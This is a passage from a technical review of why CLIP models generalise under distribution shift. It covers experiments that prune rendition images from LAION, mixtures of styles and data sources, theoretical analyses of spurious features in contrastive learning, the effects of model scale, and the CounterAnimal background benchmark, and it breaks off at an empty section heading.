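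Near copies of the test images therefore help, but most of the accuracy remains without them. When ImageNet's training images were added to LAION, the model trained on data pruned for sketches scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. The baseline for ImageNet classifiers predicts only about 14% on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP's training data lead it to learn more general features, and that similarity to the test images is a minor cause of its accuracy.

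Their rule deletes drawings that resemble particular test images but, as they point out, leaves millions of others in place. A model could still learn from those what drawings look like.

### Removing the whole domain

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues closed this gap by removing the style itself (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, mainly by texture. Images with fine-grained texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, as renditions. A third label covered ambiguous cases.

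They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort all of LAION-200M, with thresholds strict enough for 98% precision on validation images. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. Because the thresholds were so strict, nearly 64% of LAION-200M ended up in neither set. They also cleaned the test sets, which included images from outside their intended domains. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, which is meant to contain renditions, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous.

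They trained about 28 CLIP models, all ViT-B/32, on different subsets. The four models below were each trained on about 57 million images. The figures are averages over the cleaned test sets.

| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images swapped for renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
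| Random part of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions was less than half that of a model trained on a random sample. The two models with swapped images are the best control. LAION-Natural lacks the ambiguous images as well as the renditions, so the missing ambiguous images might have caused the drop, but adding back renditions alone was enough to reverse it. (The researchers did not balance the object classes between the natural and rendition sets, so part of the effect could come from there.)

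Training on more natural images did not narrow the gap. At every dataset size tested, from 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on natural images reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally large random samples on most rendition test sets. The largest of these datasets is still much smaller than LAION-2B, but the ratio shows no sign of rising with data scale.

Natural images do help with accuracy on renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, and 17.8% is well above chance. That figure may slightly overstate the invariance, because the filter for natural images was only 95% precise on a separate test set and probably let some renditions through.

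### How both results can hold

The two experiments removed different images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new classifiers to the older pruned datasets and found that pruning for ImageNet-R had deleted 2.4 million of the 15.7 million clear renditions in LAION-200M, leaving 13.3 million. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the dataset pruned for all six test sets at once, compared with 7.9% before pruning.

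So CLIP needs drawings in its training data to do well on test drawings, but they don't have to be near copies. The 2023 measurements are still valid, but they don't show that CLIP learned to generalise far beyond its training data, because the model that scored 44.8% on sketches was trained on millions of other renditions.

This explanation applies only to renditions. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION, so exposure to art doesn't explain CLIP's advantage on those datasets. Exposure to odd viewpoints and cluttered rooms might still explain it, since these experiments didn't filter out such images.

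*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and found that it got worse on datasets that differ more from ImageNet. The paper takes this as consistent with an explanation based on exposure to the test domains. This is weaker evidence than results from training from scratch, because fine-tuning can also overwrite features that were general to begin with.

### What other styles contribute

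If photographs alone teach little about drawings, paintings and clip art might teach more. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with mixtures they built themselves. They started from mostly natural images with captions, and added images from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same 345 classes in several styles. They kept the total size of the training sets comparable, so differences between models reflect the mixture and not the volume. The test always used the same held-out classes, drawn in the style under study. For sketches the results were:

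| Training mixture | Accuracy on sketches of held-out classes |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs and sketches of some DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of some DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Photographs and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
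| Photographs, other styles and sketches that include the held-out classes | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings and other styles to the training data, but no sketches, raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points. This is the clearest evidence that diversity gives CLIP some real invariance. Exposure still helps more, since the model trained on sketches of the tested classes scored another 14 points higher.

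In the third and fourth rows, unexpectedly, adding sketches of some classes either did not improve accuracy on sketches of the other classes or slightly reduced it. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut that used sketch style as a spurious feature. If every training sketch shows one of a limited set of classes, the model can learn to favour those classes whenever it gets a sketch. To test this, they replaced the sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points. The replacements came from a different collection, ImageNet-Sketch, so the shortcut may not account for the whole rise. Still, the result suggests that new data can create spurious correlations as well as break them.

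A model trained on a diverse mixture largely failed to recognise Quickdraw's very rough doodles when it had not seen their classes as doodles in training. Its accuracy was 1.7% on these classes, compared with 50.7% on classes it had seen as doodles. Removing the style's name from the captions moved the doodles' vectors closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the classes not seen as doodles fell to 0.7%. The encoder processed doodles with neurons and connections that overlapped less with those it used for other styles. The model had apparently learned to process doodles separately, so it could not apply what it knew about the other classes from photographs.

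Kempf and colleagues use these results to reinterpret the pruning experiment. Their model trained on other styles and on sketches of unrelated classes reached 36.9% accuracy, which is 83% of the 44.3% reached by the model that had also seen sketches of the tested classes. The model trained on data pruned for ImageNet-Sketch kept 89% of its accuracy. Both models may have combined general knowledge of sketches with knowledge of the objects from photographs. The two experiments are only roughly comparable, because the pruning rule doesn't guarantee the removal of every sketch of a tested class, and the new models trained on roughly 0.5 to 10 million images rather than the 190 million used in the pruning experiment.

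This kind of combination is simple if the encoder adds up style and content. Suppose the vector for a sketch of a dog is the sum of a "sketch" part and a "dog" part, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

$$u_{\text{sketch, dog}}=u_{\text{sketch, cat}}+u_{\text{photo, dog}}-u_{\text{photo, cat}}$$

and a model that has seen the three combinations on the right has all it needs for the one on the left. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, prove that with such a structure, two observed combinations for each value of a property are enough to generalise to all the others.

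Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch on simple controlled images, varying the number of images separately from the number of combinations of attributes such as colour and shape. More images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new combinations, but more values of each attribute and more combinations did. With few combinations, the models relied on spurious features, and the additive structure appeared only when diversity was high. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, tested with a small classifier on top, did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly. The training experiments support the case for diversity over volume, but they used no captions or web data, so they don't show how much diversity CLIP would need.

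### Mixing sources

Combining every available dataset is not necessarily a good plan. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources followed the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy.

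Other models were trained on a mixture of YFCC and LAION, with 7.5 million pairs from each. When their accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was plotted against their ImageNet accuracy, they fell on a line between those for the two sources alone. Models trained on all 30 million pairs fell on nearly the same line, so doubling the data did not recover the robustness lost by mixing the better source with the worse one.

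A simplified model with two classes shows why. Let $\theta$ be the direction that the training data teach a linear classifier, and let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the directions that best separate the classes in the ordinary and the shifted test set. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for how clean the signal is in each test set, the slope of the line is

$$\text{slope}=\frac{r_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{r_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}$$

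The number of training examples affects both accuracies in the same way and cancels out. A mixture of $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples teaches a weighted average of the two sources' directions. Its slope then has the form

$$\frac{n_1a_1+n_2a_2}{n_1b_1+n_2b_2}$$

where $a_1/b_1$ and $a_2/b_2$ are the slopes of the separate sources. With positive terms, such a fraction always lies between the two. The mixture can't beat the better source on this measure, however much data it contains.

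Real CLIP models aren't linear, but they behaved much like this. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of a model trained on YFCC and a model trained on LAION, and the result fell on the same line as a single model trained on both. Training on both sources together gave no visible extra robustness over averaging the two separately trained models. One might expect extra robustness if joint training had taught the model a more general idea of each object.

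This seems to conflict with the gain Kempf and colleagues found from adding other styles, but the comparisons differ. Nguyen and colleagues compare a mixture with the best single source for a given test, and each of their sources already covers several styles. Kempf and colleagues compare a mixture with photographs alone, and even in their experiments some added styles helped a great deal while others slightly lowered accuracy. Diversity helps when the new material has something in common with the test domain, while adding unrelated material mainly reduces the share of useful data.

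Dilution can also be worthwhile. In the LAION experiments, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered performance on natural images by less than a point and raised it on renditions by 23 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the best ratio of natural images to renditions stayed about the same at different dataset sizes, but their paper reports that ratio inconsistently. The text gives between one and three natural images per rendition, while a figure caption gives the reverse.

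### What remains of CLIP's advantage

Shi and colleagues predict accuracy under distribution shift from two reference tests, ImageNet and a set of LAION images whose captions match an ImageNet class. Their result fits well with the idea that exposure to the test domain improves accuracy. The LAION test presumably contains drawings and paintings, as ImageNet-R does, so a model's score on it reflects how well the model handles such images. Among models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy. Adding the LAION test raised this to 98%.

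For the downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, the effective robustness on each test set, in percentage points, was:

| Test set | ImageNet as the only reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 6.9 | −1.4 |

The advantage disappears almost entirely on sketches, where exposure should matter most. Part of it remains on ImageNet-R, and the source of that remainder is unclear. The same correction also removes most of the apparent advantage of ImageNet models on shifted versions of CIFAR-10, reducing the average from 2.6 points to about zero. So the effect isn't limited to CLIP or to captions.

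All of these studies reuse test sets from the ImageNet era, and Shi and colleagues note that such tests may now be familiar to models trained on web data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem with ImageNet-C, a standard test set of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs, because similar images were easy to find in LAION. The paper introduces six distortions that should be very rare online, including one that rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures and one that cuts it into bent vertical lines. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new test set is about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

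Average accuracy across 58 models was much lower on the new distortions than on ImageNet-C, as expected if exposure had inflated the older scores. Yet the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Exposure can hardly explain that, so some models do generalise to images unlike anything in their training data. However, many of the 58 were trained further on ImageNet after their web training, so we can't credit their success to diverse web data alone.

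## Why contrastive training learns spurious features

In the experiments so far, adding different data often changed what CLIP could recognise, while adding more of the same data did little. The reason is easy to see in a simplified CLIP that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyse in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They wanted to explain why real CLIP models lose accuracy on CounterAnimal, their test of animals in common and unusual surroundings.

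### A model with two features

Suppose there are two classes, polar bears ($y=1$) and brown bears ($y=-1$), and two backgrounds, snow ($a=1$) and grass ($a=-1$). Each image-caption pair comes from two hidden numbers. The invariant feature depends on the animal, and the spurious feature depends on the background:

$$z_{\text{inv}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2),\qquad z_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(\mu_{\text{spu}}\,a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2),\qquad \Pr(a=y)=p_{\text{spu}}$$

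Here $\mu_{\text{spu}}$ is the strength of the background signal, which may be high because the background fills most of the picture, and $p_{\text{spu}}$ is the share of training pairs in which background and animal agree. The image and the caption each encode both numbers, with some noise.

The encoders are linear, so each one just multiplies its input by a matrix, $W_I$ for images and $W_T$ for text. The loss replaces CLIP's logarithms and exponentials with plain differences between similarities:

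$$L=\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\big[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\|W_I^\top W_T\|_F^2$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, $n$ is the number of pairs, and the last term stops the weights from growing without limit. This loss has a simple minimum. The trained model weights each combination of an image feature and a text feature by their covariance in the training data. A prompt that names class $\hat y$ without mentioning a background then gets the score

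$$s(\hat y)\propto\hat y\big[(1+\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2)\,z_{\text{inv}}+c\,z_{\text{spu}}\big]$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the invariant and the spurious feature. Snow in the image therefore raises the score of "a photo of a polar bear", although the prompt says nothing about snow.

Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues bounds the error on images whose background points to the wrong class. It assumes that the invariant feature varies more than the spurious one, that $p_{\text{spu}}$ is close to 1, that the inputs have at least on the order of $n$ dimensions, and that the spurious feature is strong: $\mu_{\text{spu}}\geq(\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+2)/2$. Then, with high probability, the error is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_1)$, up to a term that vanishes as $n$ grows, with

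$$\kappa_1=\frac{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+2-2\mu_{\text{spu}}p_{\text{spu}}}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2)^2\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+(2\mu_{\text{spu}}p_{\text{spu}}-1)^2\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}}$$

Take $\sigma_{\text{inv}}=1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}=0.5$ and $p_{\text{spu}}=0.95$. At $\mu_{\text{spu}}=1.5$, the weakest background the theorem covers, $\kappa_1$ is 0.07 and the bound is about 0.47, close to a coin flip. At $\mu_{\text{spu}}=2.5$, $\kappa_1$ is −0.64 and the bound is about 0.74. (These numbers are only illustrative, since the theorem is about the limit where $p_{\text{spu}}$ approaches 1.)

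The formula seems to contain a slip. By the definitions above, the covariance $c$ is $\mu_{\text{spu}}(2p_{\text{spu}}-1)$, but the proof uses $2\mu_{\text{spu}}p_{\text{spu}}-1$. The proof also gives the background signal a mean of ±1 at test time, when it should be $\pm\mu_{\text{spu}}$. Working directly from the definitions gives

$$\kappa=\frac{1+\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2-\mu_{\text{spu}}^2(2p_{\text{spu}}-1)}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2)^2\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+\mu_{\text{spu}}^2(2p_{\text{spu}}-1)^2\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}}$$

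The two versions agree when $\mu_{\text{spu}}=1$ and differ elsewhere:

| $\mu_{\text{spu}}$ | $p_{\text{spu}}$ | Error, published formula | Error, from the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

In the last row, the background carries no information about the animal, so the only errors should come from overlap between the two animals, which is 16%. The published formula does not reflect this. Correcting it leaves the qualitative conclusion unchanged, and for strong backgrounds makes the result worse for CLIP.

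### Why volume alone leaves the correlation in place

The number of training pairs, $n$, doesn't appear in $\kappa_1$. It only affects the sampling error, which is the distance between the training set's covariance and that of the distribution it came from. If 95% of polar bears on the web stand on snow, training on a billion pairs instead of a million gives the model a more precise estimate of that correlation but doesn't stop the model from relying on it.

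Diversity acts through $p_{\text{spu}}$. Adding polar bears on grass and brown bears on snow lowers the covariance, which reduces the weight the model puts on the background. In the table, lowering agreement from 95% to 50% cuts the error from 0.94 to 0.16 with the same number of examples.

Wang and colleagues also showed this effect in an experiment. They trained models on 10,610 coloured handwritten digits from two classes, with the digit's shape matching the label 90% of the time. On a test set with the colour correlation reversed, the contrastive model scored 81.9% when the training colours matched the label 75% of the time, and 50.1% when they matched it 90% of the time.

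The training loss doesn't penalize using the correlation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regression, relying on a spurious correlation can lower the error on new data from the training distribution. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that, early in training, supervised networks learn a frequent and strong spurious feature faster than the invariant one.

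This argument considers only an increase in the number of examples, with the mixture held fixed. A web crawl ten times larger may include rarer surroundings, which would also change $p_{\text{spu}}$. A deep network could also learn something from a large absolute number of exceptions, which affect a linear encoder only as a fraction of the total. So the theorem doesn't rule out a benefit from bigger web datasets, but it does show that any benefit has to come from something other than more examples of the same mixture.

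### Fine-tuning on coloured backgrounds

To test the theory on real encoders, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, which has nine classes of object on coloured backgrounds. In training, each class has its own colour 80% of the time and one of ten other colours the rest of the time. The shifted test set pairs the classes with different colours at random. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models either with the contrastive loss or as ordinary supervised classifiers:

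| Image encoder | Fine-tuning | Ordinary test | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive, captions name the object | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive, captions name object and colour | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Contrastive, captions name the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
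| ViT-B/16 | Contrastive, captions name object and colour | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Guessing would give about 11% accuracy, so most of these models are using colour to choose a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss offers no real protection against this. The result for ViT-B/16 with object-only captions is less clear-cut, because it kept 21% accuracy, against 1.3% for the supervised version. The researchers also chose the training settings by accuracy on the ordinary test, where models that use colour score higher.

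Evaluated zero-shot, before fine-tuning, the same encoders lost less than two points on the shifted colours. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained with a contrastive loss will learn a spurious correlation from a small, biased dataset, but not that CLIP had already learned this one from web pretraining.

A stronger shortcut has a similar effect. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added meaningless identifiers to both the image and its caption, so that a model could match the pair without using the scene. A fine-tuned CLIP and a smaller model trained from scratch both mainly learned the identifiers and suppressed other information that image and caption shared. Two methods designed to prevent this helped only partly. Few web images contain such an easy shortcut, but the experiment shows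 that the loss does little to make a model learn other shared information once it can match pairs easily.

### How captions can help

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of model but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue, against Fang and colleagues, that the loss and the captions contribute to CLIP's robustness alongside the training images, and they give two mechanisms.

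One is contrast within a class. A classifier that only has to output "cow" can rely on green grass, which looks much the same in every picture, and ignore the animals, which vary. A contrastive model also has to distinguish one cow's caption from another's. If the captions describe the cows, it has to represent how the cows differ, which produces the $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ term in the weight $1+\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$. Hard negatives, wrong captions chosen to resemble the right one, add to this pressure. Xue and colleagues prove that with $\sigma_{\text{inv}}=1$ and a nearly perfect spurious correlation, the contrastive model correctly classifies about 69% of the images with a misleading background, while a supervised model correctly classifies at most a third.

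The other mechanism is sharing features between classes. Trees in photos labelled "tree" usually have green leaves, but a bare tree may stand behind a wolf. The label "wolf" doesn't train a supervised model to recognize that tree. If the caption mentions the tree, a contrastive model can learn to separate trees from greenness.

The proof for this second mechanism uses $2m$ classes. Each class has a spurious feature $\alpha$ times as strong as its invariant one, and both features also appear, independently and at a fraction $\beta$ of their usual strength, in images of other classes. The contrastive model becomes perfectly accurate under the shift if

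$$\beta^2m>\frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta)}{1-\beta}-1+\beta^2$$

With $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, this requires more than 3,584 classes. A supervised model stays below 60% in the same setting. So a wider range of concepts can help even when every image of a given class has the same spurious feature. The value of $p_{\text{spu}}$ for that class doesn't measure this kind of diversity.

The captions have to be detailed enough, however. If they mention each feature unrelated to the image's class with probability $\pi$, the contrastive model needs

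$$\pi>\frac{(1+\beta)\alpha^2-1+\beta}{(1-\beta)\beta^2(m-1)}$$

For 10,000 classes and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that is about 36%. Below the threshold, accuracy is at most 50%.

### Where the two analyses part

The papers use essentially the same formula for the two-feature model, but at different strengths of the spurious feature. Xue and colleagues fix $\mu_{\text{spu}}$ at 1, as strong as the invariant feature, while Wang and colleagues require it to be at least 1.5 when $\sigma_{\text{inv}}=1$. With the values used above, the error on misleading backgrounds is about 0.30 at $\mu_{\text{spu}}=1$ and rises above one half near $\mu_{\text{spu}}=1.5$. So which theorem describes CLIP better depends on how prominent the spurious feature is, and probably differs between a snowfield that fills the frame and a small object in the corner.

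The papers also make different comparisons. Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues shows that CLIP's error can be large, but it includes no result for supervised learning, so their claim that the contrastive loss has no advantage depends on their experiments. The theorem also covers only two classes, so it can't represent features shared between many classes.

ColoredCOCO is not a fair test of Xue and colleagues' mechanisms either, because its captions name the object without describing it. Xue and colleagues show that, in the two-feature model, captions reduce reliance on the spurious feature only if they describe variation in the invariant feature. Describing variation in the spurious feature makes no difference. If the captions give only class names, accuracy on misleading backgrounds falls to about 50% in the limit, even at $\mu_{\text{spu}}=1$.

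Experiments with more realistic training suggest that captions modestly improve robustness. Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using COCO and Conceptual Captions, and found that replacing captions with labels made the contrastive models less robust. In a separate experiment, removing the contrast between pairs of the same class also reduced robustness. But the contrastive models were less accurate than the supervised ones on unshifted data and had similar accuracy on shifted data, so their advantage appears only after correcting for accuracy on unshifted data.

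Kempf and colleagues also trained supervised classifiers on their mixtures of styles and found CLIP slightly but consistently more robust, though the two were sometimes comparable when a whole style was missing from training. Both improved with more diverse styles. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) finds that more descriptive captions make CLIP's predictions less biased by how common each class is in the training data. But *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP performed worse when newly written, richer captions entirely replaced the original web text, and suggests that the contrastive loss makes poor use of the extra detail.

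### When larger models rely more on spurious features

We can learn little about model scale from either theorem, because the number of parameters doesn't appear in $\kappa_1$. The best-known reason to expect larger models to do worse comes from supervised learning. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied overparameterized models, which are large enough to fit every training example. They used reweighting, a common remedy that makes rare groups, such as water birds on land, count more in the loss.

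On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which blond hair correlates with gender, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The largest network's worst-group error exceeded 60%, even though its average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and models that fitted all the training data had at least 42.4%.

Their explanation is that a large model can fit the exceptions by memorising them. It can use the background for most birds and memorise the few that don't match, or it can use the bird itself and memorise every bird that is hard to recognise. Training favours the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising an example costs weight. In their linear model, with $n$ examples of which $n_{\min}$ go against the correlation,

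$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2\leq\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},\qquad \|w_{\text{invariant}}\|^2\geq\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

where the $\gamma$s are constants and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is the size of the noise available for memorising. If exceptions are rare and the spurious feature is the cleaner signal, the spurious solution is cheaper. Doubling the dataset at the same proportions doubles both $n_{\min}$ and $n$, so it hardly changes which solution wins.

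Changing the proportions of groups in the training data reduces worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups in CelebA by discarding all but 3.4% of the data. A large model trained on the remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on the full dataset. Larger models also did better on the worst group in simulations with balanced groups.

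This probably does not apply to CLIP's pretraining. An individual correlation on the web may well be strong enough, and some public models see their data many times. One LAION-2B checkpoint, for example, is labelled as trained on 34 billion samples, or about 15 passes through the dataset. But fitting every pair would require memorising billions of often vague or noisy captions, and most CLIP models have far fewer parameters than training pairs. Pretraining also has no labelled groups to reweight. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) similarly distinguishes the standard supervised setting from the pretraining of large vision-language models, which uses broad data and no task-specific label.

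Without reweighting, the harm from size largely disappears, even in supervised experiments. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training gave poor worst-group error at every size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several architectures under ordinary training. Larger models trained from scratch did no worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and a language task, with no clear change on CelebA. These results fit CLIP better than the reweighted ones do, and larger CLIP models also tend to lose less accuracy on CounterAnimal. Sagawa and colleagues' warning still applies when someone fine-tunes a large encoder on a small dataset and upweights rare groups to correct a known bias, because the correction can stop working once the model fits every example.

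## Background cues as models and datasets grow

Researchers have mainly used pictures of animals to test whether CLIP models rely less on backgrounds as models and datasets grow. A theorem by Wang and colleagues predicts that more data of the same kind won't help, and their measurements on the CounterAnimal dataset mostly support this. The same measurements suggest that larger models and better-filtered data do help. Critics doubt that backgrounds cause most of the accuracy lost on CounterAnimal. If they are right, a model could lose less accuracy without relying less on the background.

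### Building CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, for animals that are also ImageNet classes and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed mislabelled, damaged and cluttered pictures, then labelled the backgrounds by hand as snow, grass, water, sky and so on.

Next they ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs on the model's best background became the "easy" group and those on its worst background the "hard" group. The set covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

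The researchers classified photographs as hard based on the model's failures, not on how rare the backgrounds were. To check whether the model also did worse on rarer backgrounds, they retrieved the 100 images in LAION-5B that best matched each animal's name and counted the backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table. Arctic foxes were an exception. They appeared slightly more often on grass (26 images) than on snow (23), but the model did far better on snow.

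### Model size, data size and curation

Accuracies below are averages over the 45 animals, in percent, and the drop is in percentage points.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11 | 52.17 | 20.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.74 | 73.13 | 12.61 |
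| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.81 | 73.32 | 13.49 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

The four largest LAION-2B models all use 14-pixel patches, so patch size can't explain why the drop shrinks from 15.96 to 10.61 points among them. Training length might explain some of the change. A ViT-G/14 that saw 12 billion samples, in smaller batches, had a drop of 15.26 points, compared with 13.49 for the version that saw 34 billion. That difference is about as large as some of the differences between model sizes.

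The improvement also looks less impressive when we compare error rates. ViT-L/14 misclassifies 17.8% of the easy photographs and 33.7% of the hard ones, while ViT-bigG/14 misclassifies 12.4% and 23.0%. The larger model makes fewer errors in both groups, but both models misclassify hard photographs about 1.9 times as often as easy ones. Wang and colleagues find that larger models also have higher effective robustness, so the conclusion about scale depends on the measure.

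More data of the same kind did little. LAION-2B is almost six times as large as LAION-400M, but using it lowered the drop by only 0.94 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.63 points for ViT-L/14. (ViT-B/32 gained 6 points, but its LAION-400M version is the model that selected the photographs, which inflates its own drop.)

Data curation reduced the drop more than scale did. Training ViT-L/14 on DataComp-1B, a smaller dataset than LAION-2B, reduced the drop to 9.39 points, less than the much larger ViT-bigG/14's. With DFN data, the drop was 10.22 points. But the DataComp model still makes 1.9 times as many errors on the hard group as on the easy one, as the LAION models do.

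### CLIP against ImageNet models

Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained on ImageNet labels are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP models. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, loses 7.65 points. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet loses 9.99, about half as much as the LAION versions of the same encoder. CLIP models did better on the older tests built around ImageNet.

This comparison is biased because the photographs were selected using a CLIP model. A test built from one model's mistakes will be especially hard for that model and closely related models, just as ImageNet-A is for the ResNet-50 used to select its images. Some of the difficulty doesn't carry over to other CLIP models. For example, the ViT-B/16 trained on the same LAION-400M data did 9 points better on the hard photographs of beavers than on the easy ones.

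The researchers reply that the bias is deliberate, since they wanted a test of the correlations that CLIP learns. In an appendix they repeat the whole procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 choosing the easy and hard backgrounds, and call the result CounterAnimal-I. The drops on the two sets are:

| Model | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.37 | 27.74 |
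| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 9.99 | 18.42 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 7.65 | 12.67 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 20.00 | 16.53 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 15.96 | 15.75 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 9.39 | 11.82 |

On CounterAnimal-I, CLIP looks more robust than the ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that web data and ImageNet contain different spurious correlations, so each kind of model needs its own test. That seems right, but it also means neither set can show which kind of model is more robust in general. The strongest CLIP model they tested, a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B with images 384 pixels wide, loses 6.56 points on CounterAnimal and 9.36 on CounterAnimal-I, less than any of the 15 ImageNet models on either set.

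CounterAnimal-I also weakens the scaling results. From ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG/14, the LAION-2B models lose 15.75, 12.72, 16.31 and 12.36 points, so the drop does not shrink steadily with model size. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B cuts the drop of ViT-B/16 by 4 points, compared with less than 1 on CounterAnimal. The finding that model scale helps and data scale doesn't therefore depends partly on which model was used to choose the photographs.

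### How much of the gap comes from the background

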